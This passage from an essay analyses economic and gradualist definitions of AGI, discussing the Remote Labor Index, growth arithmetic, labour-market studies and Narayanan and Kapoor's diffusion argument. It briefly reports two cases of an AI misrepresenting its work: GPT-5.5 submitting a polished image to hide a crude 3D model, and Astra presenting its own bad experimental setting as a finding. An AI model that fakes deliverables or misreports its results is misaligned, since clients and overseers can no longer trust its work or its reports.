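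The other reason is that most people care mainly about AGI's economic effects. Most accountants, for example, care more about whether a machine will lower their wages than about whether it has metacognition. OpenAI's Charter reflects the same concern when it defines AGI by "economically valuable work".

### Indicators from narrow to broad

| Indicator | What would count as arrival | When the signal comes |
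|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks | AI does most of a broad sample of commissioned work to a professional standard | Soon after a model's release, before most firms have used it |
| Employment test | Machines can do the jobs that people hold | Early if potential is enough, years later if machines must actually hold the jobs |
| Occupations automated | Employers no longer need people in most occupations | Years after the capability exists |
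| Labour's share of income | Wages shrink to a small part of national income | Possibly not until almost all work is automatic |
| Growth of total output | World output grows about ten times as fast as before, or doubles within a few years | Last, after several years of data |

The employment test comes from Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. He wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of single-purpose programs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he later relaxed the test, so that programs need only have the potential to automate jobs completely. Machines would pass the relaxed test years earlier, and it is again a capability threshold, because a machine can have that potential before anyone employs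 it.

Whole occupations are a much more demanding measure than tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, and the chances are independent. AI then has only a 12% chance of being able to do the whole job (0.9²⁰). In practice the chances aren't independent, but the share of whole jobs that AI can do will still lag well behind the share of tasks.

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. If machines did nearly all the work, most income would probably go to their owners. A single company's profit is a cruder measure of AGI, though OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on a threshold of $100 billion.

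The broadest indicators concern growth. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "transformative AI" instead of AGI. He meant AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", as quoted by jasmi.news. A system could meet this definition even if it lacked many human abilities.

Ajeya Cotra quantified this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated that the Industrial Revolution made world output grow about ten times as fast, raising growth from 0.1% to roughly 1% a year. A similar acceleration today would raise growth from 2 or 3% a year to between 20 and 30%. Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so, like Nilsson's relaxed test, it is about what AI could do to the economy.

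The AI researcher Paul Christiano used doubling times instead. At 3% growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano called the transition slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even his "slow" transition would be faster than anything in economic history. The criterion is meant to measure how abrupt the change is, but someone who looks for AGI in output would count either doubling as its arrival. Nobody could confirm a four-year doubling until the four years were over.

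### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measure based on paid tasks. It contains 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 29 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

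Each project has a client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. One project is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds, with five animations of their features. Another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work without asking questions.

Three trained evaluators then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They overlook small flaws in the AI's work if the freelancer's work has them too. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the majority judges the AI's work at least as good as the human's. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, and the researchers checked every success again by hand. The researchers also keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train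 on them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the freelancers had charged for the projects each agent completed. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its share of the money was half its share of the projects, because it had succeeded mainly on cheap ones.

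### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By February 2026 the record had risen only to about 4%, but progress then became much faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) reported that update in *Import AI 464* in July, with a slightly higher figure for Fable 5.

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model an automation rate of 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In thirteen months, AI went from failing nearly all of these projects to completing about two in five. If the arrival of AGI means automating more than half of them, Fable 5.2 was about nine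 percentage points short.

Some of the increase came from the researchers improving the models' working conditions. The earliest agents typically had an hour for each project. By the summer of 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised their drafts until they had fixed the problems. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

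But the tools alone can't explain most of the improvement. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 under nearly the same conditions, apart from the budget.

In its table, Anthropic gives the 41.3% without naming the graders, and the choice of grader can greatly affect the result. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. The judge ranked the models in the right order but greatly overestimated how often the newest ones succeeded.

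One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. A client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a 3D model and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the model could tell. So AI can fake paid work too, and the index is hard to game because the people who check the work are skilled.

### Work the index leaves out

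The Remote Labor Index covers a narrower range of work than its name suggests. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser. The remaining projects are mostly design, video, audio, architecture and other work that people can judge by looking or listening.

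Some of these exclusions make the index harder than remote work as a whole. The researchers dropped content writing because AI could already do many such projects, so including them would have revealed little about progress. A random sample of remote work would include these projects, and they would probably raise AI's score. Leaving out meetings and colleagues, however, makes the index easier. The index therefore doesn't measure what share of all remote work AI can do, but it's still good evidence of change because the projects stay the same.

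The results can vary greatly with the choice of tasks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Its tasks, which experts invented, are mostly research and writing and take about seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the best model equalled or beat human experts on 74% of GDPval tasks, when the record on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Someone could have used the GDPval figure to argue that AGI had arrived, or the Remote Labor Index figure to argue that it was far off.

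Longer projects are also not necessarily harder for AI. On METR's software tasks, AI fails more often when the task takes a person longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such trend among its freelance projects. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace the freelancers. Brand and Burnham think AI would change the freelancers' jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with less time spent making things and more spent planning, delegating and checking. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a standard that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He grants that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

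*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's trial of AI models on its own staff's work. Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, but every piece of work would still have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented the failures as a major finding about the models. An employer who has to find such mistakes saves much less than 65% of the labour. The exception was a simple chart-making task, which Fable 5.1 did well enough that Epoch has partly handed it over.

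### Why most work need not mean explosive growth

Simple arithmetic shows that output would not necessarily grow explosively even if AI could do most economically valuable work.

Imagine that one unit of output takes one hour of human work, spread over many tasks, and that every task is necessary in a fixed proportion. AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share s of the hour, and does them for free. Each unit now takes only 1 − s hours of human work. If people move to the remaining tasks and work as many hours in total as before, output rises to

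1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. The last column spreads the change over 20 years.

| Share of work AI does | Output multiplied by | Growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% |

A machine that did half of all work would double output. Spread over 20 years, that doubling would add 3.5% a year, close to the world economy's ordinary growth rate. Even if the machine did 90% of all work, growth would stay below Cotra's 20 to 30% unless the change took much less than 20 years. Growth from this source would end once AI stopped taking over new tasks.

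Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. Raising the automated share of work from 50% to 60% increases output by a quarter, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles output. For output to keep growing by 25% a year, the share of work that people still do would have to shrink by a fifth every year.

This result depends on several assumptions, some of which may make it too low and others too high. Output rises by more than the formula implies if customers can replace some of what people provide with what AI provides cheaply, or if AI speeds up the invention of better machines and methods. The second possibility is why people who expect explosive growth emphasize automated research. Output rises by less if the remaining tasks are short of land, energy or equipment, or if displaced workers can't do them. In the extreme case where no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output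 doesn't rise at all, because those tasks get only the hours they got before and the displaced workers are unemployed.

AI also isn't free. If it costs a fraction c of the human work it replaces, the formula becomes

1 / (1 − s + cs)

If AI does 90% of the work at a fifth of the human cost, output rises 3.6 times, instead of the ten times it would rise if AI were free. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. AI may therefore be able to do a task without being worth using for it.

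Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to real data and predicts a very small gain in productivity. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that over ten years AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of under 0.7% for the decade. The multiplication is sound, but the inputs come from studies of early chatbots, and the share of tasks in particular now looks much too low.

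By the same arithmetic, labour's share of income could be a late signal. While AI is free and people do the only scarce tasks, all the income goes to people. Their wages rise as fast as output until machines can do the last task, when human work loses its scarcity value. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, presents a related model in which wages can rise for a long time and then collapse when automation is complete, though they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that AGI was far away.

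### Measured effects so far

Studies of real workplaces mostly cover weaker models than those of late 2026, because researchers need time to collect payroll and tax records. The effects they have measured fall far short of a transformation.

AI has raised productivity in some jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers. The workers' company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

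By contrast, AI slowed down the sixteen experienced programmers in a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. They did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and the tools are now out of date. METR later had trouble repeating it because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The trial still shows that people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can't replace measurement.

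The most striking evidence on employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from the largest American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, fell by 13% after late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little. The comparison allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, but it isn't an experiment, so something else that hurt junior programmers in those years could explain part of the fall.

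For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users said AI saved them about 3% of their working time, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 1%. This doesn't contradict the American study, because an average over all workers can hide a drop in the hiring of beginners, and the two countries' labour markets differ.

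*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and lower employment by 0.7%. If they are right, AI will add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. They may be wrong, since AI is improving quickly, but nothing in these studies looks like the arrival of AGI by the broader indicators.

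### Late signals, new tasks and free goods

The economic effects of AGI may appear late, which is the most serious practical problem with economic definitions. A government that waits for output to double will have missed its chance to prepare. *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes a deeper version of this objection, arguing that outperforming people at most valuable work isn't a property of an AI system at all. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. No laboratory test could settle that, so on this argument we can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

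Defenders can answer that paid-task measures are available early, since Fable 5.2 had a score on the Remote Labor Index when it was released. But this answer partly gives up the view, because such a measure shows what AI can do with a well-specified project, and someone still has to predict what will happen when firms try to use it. The earlier an economic indicator is available, the more it resembles the capability tests it was supposed to improve on.

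*AI as Normal Technology* expects workers to shift to tasks machines can't yet do as AI makes other kinds of work cheap, so "most economically valuable work" would keep changing. A fixed list of jobs avoids this problem, but machines could automate most of the list without being AGI. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and today fewer than two in a hundred do, so farm machinery long ago automated most of the work that a list from 1800 would have included.

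Mazeika and colleagues think AI differs from such machines. Calculators took over the work of human calculators, but they couldn't do the jobs those people moved to next. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for it, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. If so, the decisive evidence would be how quickly AI takes over kinds of work that didn't exist when its makers trained it, which none of the commonly used indicators measures.

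Finally, output statistics miss much of what people get for free. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, counts goods and services mostly at the price people pay. If someone stops paying a translator and uses a free chatbot, measured spending can fall even though the person is better off. To estimate this gap, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans in 2025 how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which implied a benefit of about $97 billion a year, far more than AI companies earned from those users. That is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so the unmeasured benefit was too small to amount to an industrial revolution at that point. The gap could grow much larger if AI came to provide good medical advice or teaching for free. People's lives might then change a great deal while measured output barely moved.

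## The view that AGI is a gradual social transition

People who see AGI as a gradual social transition expect AI to spread and improve over many years, with no test score or growth figure marking the point at which the world has AGI.

The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They set out their general position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet rather than a new species. They still consider it important, and Narayanan compares its scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that their view can sound almost like a tautology. They say it is worth stating because many people believe instead that AI will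 soon become a superintelligence, far beyond human ability at every task.

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the idea to AGI in the essay *AGI is not a milestone*, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned, and some prominent commentators were calling it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a more competent version of o3 might well meet several definitions of AGI. It would be superhuman at chess, for example, because it could download a chess program. They doubted that meeting these definitions would have important consequences.

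### The argument from diffusion

Their argument has four steps:

1. AI changes the economy only when people and organisations use it widely.
2. That spread happens at the speed of people and organisations. With electricity, computing and the internet it took decades.
3. So no level of capability, including any that people might call AGI, will have sudden effects.
4. So when a company declares that it has built AGI, nobody has a reason to do anything differently.

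The argument relies on a standard account of how technologies spread. Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates this account with legal research. Creating a new language model is *invention*, building a legal research tool on top of it is *innovation*, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is *diffusion*. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. A better model directly speeds up only invention. People still have to develop products, train staff, reorganise the work and settle the legal questions.

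If the argument is right, a race to AGI makes little sense. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had immediate effects and whose makers knew at once that it had worked. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese AI companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They thought this gap mattered less than China's lag in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, because a lead of a few months means little if the effects take decades to appear. They advise governments to help people use AI well and safely, and businesses to test AI products carefully before adopting them.

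Step 3 follows if the first two steps hold for every important effect of AI, so critics need to find exceptions. Step 4 needs more support, because slow changes can also be a reason to act. If a government knew that a new model would replace most clerical workers over 20 years, it should immediately reconsider how many people it trains for clerical work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody could know this by examining the model.

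### Why they think AGI is visible only in hindsight

*AGI is not a milestone* sorts definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor find a serious flaw in each kind.

They think defining AGI by its *effects*, as OpenAI's Charter does, is potentially very useful, because AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would obviously matter. But they call it a "category error" to test whether a system meets such a definition in a laboratory, which can't reproduce the messiness of real jobs well enough to show even what the system could do in theory. We would have to deploy the system throughout the economy to find out, and by then it would be too late for the definition to help anyone prepare.

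Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's *internal workings*, such as whether it understands cause and effect, plans, or learns new skills as people do. Researchers can't observe these workings directly, so they use behaviour as a proxy, as in Turing's conversation test. Engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the humanlike workings the tests were supposed to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles people in every respect, so they set these definitions aside.

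Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about machines matching human intelligence depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The flaw is that developers can train a system to pass such exams without giving it the general ability the exams are meant to measure.

These flaws arise because people care about AGI for its supposed effects but want to define it by properties of the system, which are only weakly linked to those effects. The effects also depend on which products companies build, what the law allows and how employers reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

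They think that when a company releases a system, it is not yet settled whether it will transform anything, which is a stronger claim than that its effects are hard to predict. In the same way, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because its length depended on decisions people had yet to make.

Greg Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" was closer to the gradual view than it sounded. Siegler reports that he suggested future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many features of today's phones. Brockman and his critics can therefore agree that only hindsight will settle the matter. They disagree about whether Astra's abilities already make it a turning point or whether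 that depends on what people do with it.

Narayanan's later view fits badly with the claim about hindsight. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) agreed that AGI is "already here" in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, as people gradually remove the obstacles to using them. In 2025 he and Kapoor had called the long-term effects uncertain, but in the keynote he said that "we will definitely get there".

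If Narayanan can judge in 2026 that existing models are good enough, then people can identify AGI, in this economic sense, before the transformation happens. His judgment also implies that AI crossed a threshold, perhaps a blurred one, somewhere between GPT-2 and the models of 2026. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, often became incoherent within a page and could not have transformed the economy however long people spent adopting it. Narayanan can accept this and still hold that crossing the threshold had no sudden effects, but that is a weaker claim than saying AGI can be identified only in retrospect.

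### Capability and power

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that fears about AGI often confuse capability with power. Capability is a system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people let the system do. Narayanan and Kapoor find both in the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels are capabilities, while ordering materials and directing experiments require power, because a system can do them only if somebody gives it the means.

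Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher, whose job depends partly on permission to experiment on people. They say we shouldn't and won't give AI that permission, so it can't do the job, however capable it is. They think most jobs contain similar obstacles, though usually milder ones.

The distinction between power and capability also matters for safety. If the two are separate, no level of capability automatically puts AI beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. In his keynote, Narayanan said that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI's goals matched ours.

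The medical example is less decisive than it looks, because human researchers can't experiment on people freely either. They need approval from ethics committees, and nurses and technicians do much of the work. An AI system that designed the studies and left people to approve and run them would do most of what makes a medical researcher valuable, without any new legal powers.

People can also give a system power without deciding to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that chief executives could defer to on most big decisions. It objects that such a system would be hard to distinguish from AGI. If executives always followed its advice, the system would have a great deal of power even though they still formally made the decisions.

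Some capabilities also make power easier to take. Software as skilled as Astra at breaking into computer systems can gain access that nobody meant to give it. The more capable a system is, the harder people must work to limit its power. Distinguishing capability from power still helps to identify where a danger comes from.

### Programmers as a test case

Software development is a good test of the argument because AI is unusually strong at programming, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations restrict its use. If crossing a capability threshold caused sudden mass layoffs, they should appear in this field first. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that the evidence is already good enough to reject that prediction.

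Some proponents of this view divide software development into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. AI has greatly sped up coding. A study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

The gap is about what one would expect if writing code were a small part of the job, because the remaining work limits the gain. The same limit applies when AI takes over part of the work in a whole economy. Narayanan estimates that developers spend about a third of their time writing code, which would cap the gain at 50% even if AI did it instantly. In studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the share ranges from 9% to 61%, which would cap the gain at between 10% and 156%. A 30% rise in releases is within that range, though releases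 are a rough measure because some contain much more than others.

The employment figures also show a slowdown rather than a collapse. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers laid off. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, and they can cut jobs just as effectively by hiring fewer people, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

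This is strong evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without making its programmers redundant. It is weaker evidence that they will stay employed in the future, because that depends on people continuing to do the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor say these parts of the work have resisted automation for reasons other than AI's limited abilities. But one of their reasons for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is too unreliable to trust with important software, which is a limit on its abilities. Their other reason is that societies can choose to hold people responsible. That would still apply if AI became reliable, but a company could then make one engineer accountable for much more software.

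### Which obstacles could better AI remove?

The second step of the argument assumes that better AI does little to speed up its own diffusion. That assumption is more accurate for some obstacles to diffusion than for others. The left-hand column below lists obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor name, and the other two columns assess how far better AI could help with each.

| Obstacle | What better AI could do | What would remain |
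|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | Fail less often and notice its own mistakes | Checking wherever errors are costly |
| Links to existing software | Operate ordinary programs as a person does | Decisions about access and security |
| Unwritten professional knowledge | Learn from examples and from colleagues | Getting firms and workers to share it |
| Untrained staff | Need less instruction, or give it | People's willingness to change their habits |
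| Organisation of work | Help to plan the changes | Agreement on new roles and responsibilities |
| Law and regulation | Supply evidence that a use is safe | Legislation, court cases and politics |

The biggest change since 2025 has been in how AI connects to existing software. Connecting AI to a firm's systems used to require custom engineering, but an agent that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard can work with programs designed for people. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in *AGI is not a milestone* that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, though the task looks trivial. Bauschard counts computer use among Astra's major advances. If agents can use a firm's existing software, one reason to expect decades of delay is now weaker.

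But removing one obstacle helps only until the next one gets in the way. Reliability matters more once an agent can operate any program, because it can then do damage in any of them. Narayanan gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer can give it those and keep the rest for people. If it fails at random on 30% of attempts at every task, somebody has to check everything. The agent benchmarks his team examined didn't distinguish between these cases.

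Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents are, how well they cope with small changes, whether they can tell when they have failed, and whether people can repair their mistakes. Across models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle tasks where mistakes are serious, but only two of the three at once. This supports his expectation of slow change, but it also suggests that a technical improvement in reliability could make change much faster.

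Habit can delay people's adoption of a better tool even when it is one click away. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. According to figures O'Reilly quotes, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using one on a given day about a year after their release. This is good evidence that more capable tools don't spread by themselves. However, part of the obstacle was that users had to choose the model from a menu, and a company can remove that step by choosing for them.

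Old organisations may not need to change if new ones replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who plan to buy businesses such as dental practices and accounting firms and rebuild them around AI. They say the plan may be hype. If it works, competition could spread AI faster than thousands of existing firms would adopt it on their own.

### Effects that don't wait for wide adoption

The first step of the argument is most plausible if "effects" means national output or average productivity, which can't rise much until many people use AI. Other effects need only a few users. One criminal group with a model that breaks into computers can cause serious harm before most offices have adopted AI. Armed forces might also gain an advantage from a system that civilians never use. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that their analysis excludes military AI.

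Expectations can also have effects before the technology does. In a survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that executives are falling for misleading stories. They may well be right, but the people still lost their jobs. A declaration of AGI might persuade more executives to make such cuts, so a labour ministry would have reason to take notice even if it thought the declaration was nonsense.

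OpenAI delayed the release of Astra because it had found a specific danger, the model's skill at cyberattacks. Whether Astra was AGI made no difference to the decision. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can work out what to do from the label "AGI". But it counts against their broader suggestion that no capability threshold warrants action, since OpenAI had set one and acted when Astra crossed it.

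### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one possible discontinuity, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. In *AGI is not a milestone* they doubted that this would speed up progress without limit, but they admitted that they could be wrong and that it might cause some sudden effects. They called for early warning systems. They pointed out that AGI and self-improvement could arrive in either order, so meeting a definition of AGI would not be a reliable warning of self-improvement.

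This exception became more prominent in their work during 2026. In July, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement interrupts it. He separated four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any other. He compared the word "AGI" to a single name for all of Hawaii, which is fine for explorers far out at sea but confusing when they have to choose an island.

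After Astra's release, Narayanan discussed a chart in which Anthropic tracked how much of its own work AI had automated. In a post in late September, he predicted that even complete automation of tasks "won't be a phase change". He thinks AI can do anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the hard-to-define work between tasks. People would then remain a bottleneck, which he welcomes because it gives them regular chances to notice problems and intervene.

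A closed loop in which AI develops AI without people would remove those chances. Narayanan thinks regulating such a loop is more important and practical than limiting computing power or superintelligence. He thus accepts that there is a threshold worth watching for, though he wouldn't call it AGI. Regulators would need to define that threshold, which could be almost as hard as defining AGI. Narayanan himself says "self-improvement" could mean anything from automated searches for better settings, which have existed for decades, to replacing all the world's AI researchers.

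In November 2026 he and Kapoor announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, and the first item on its agenda is measuring progress towards self-improvement. The evidence so far is mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But Owen and Bye (2026) found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that agents trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gains of a method people had devised.

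Others expect an abrupt change much sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, though he adds that they might not. Narayanan's main reply is that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people, and more computing power cannot replace those trials. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster progress in models from faster change in society.

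However, we have some control over how long the outside obstacles last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise people who point to clinical trials as an obstacle without asking whether simulations or different rules could make trials faster. If such reforms succeed, diffusion will take less time than it did for earlier technologies. The forecast of decades in the second step therefore depends on institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves trying to change.

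### Other versions of the gradual view

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, also expects AGI to arrive gradually, but he doesn't object to defining it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he still used the definition from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He sees AI as an extension of computing, which has no single chart of its progress, so he was tempted to reject the question of how to chart progress in AI.

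Karpathy expects AI to take over human work gradually, along an "autonomy slider". In a call centre, for instance, AI might handle 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise several AI systems. He expects economic growth in rich countries to stay at roughly 2% a year as AGI arrives.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, calls this position indefensible, partly because it seems to deny the premise that AGI can do what people do. Karpathy's numbers make it more defensible. He guesses that work people could do from home makes up 10 to 20% of the economy. If AI did all of it for free and the people moved to other work, output would rise by 11 to 25%. Spread over 20 years, that would add 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points to annual growth, which would be easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest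 on the inventions AI might make, which this calculation leaves out. Karpathy counts inventing as one more kind of work to automate, but an economy with far more inventors may grow faster for as long as they keep inventing.

In Sam Altman's version of this view, progress is smooth but not slow. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes progress as a single smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Every exponential curve looks this way from every point, so no point stands out as the moment of arrival. A smooth curve can still be steep. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three. Altman's curve therefore does not imply the decades for adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

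Jasmine Sun, who writes jasmi.news, thinks "AGI" works better as an aspiration than as a technical milestone. She also describes it as a Schelling point, a goal on which people can converge without agreeing on the details, and a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to the group. Its users share the belief that machines will soon surpass us in intelligence. This explains why people still use the term after so many failed attempts to define it, and Sun expects to keep using it too. Her account doesn't show that there is no threshold, since people can rally around a goal that later turns out to be a definite event.

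The goal of AGI can also shape what gets built. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) describe AGI as the intended end of a programme to automate all human labour. They would prefer more research on AI that works alongside people, such as agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can intervene. If they are right, both the direction and the speed of the transition are still undecided.

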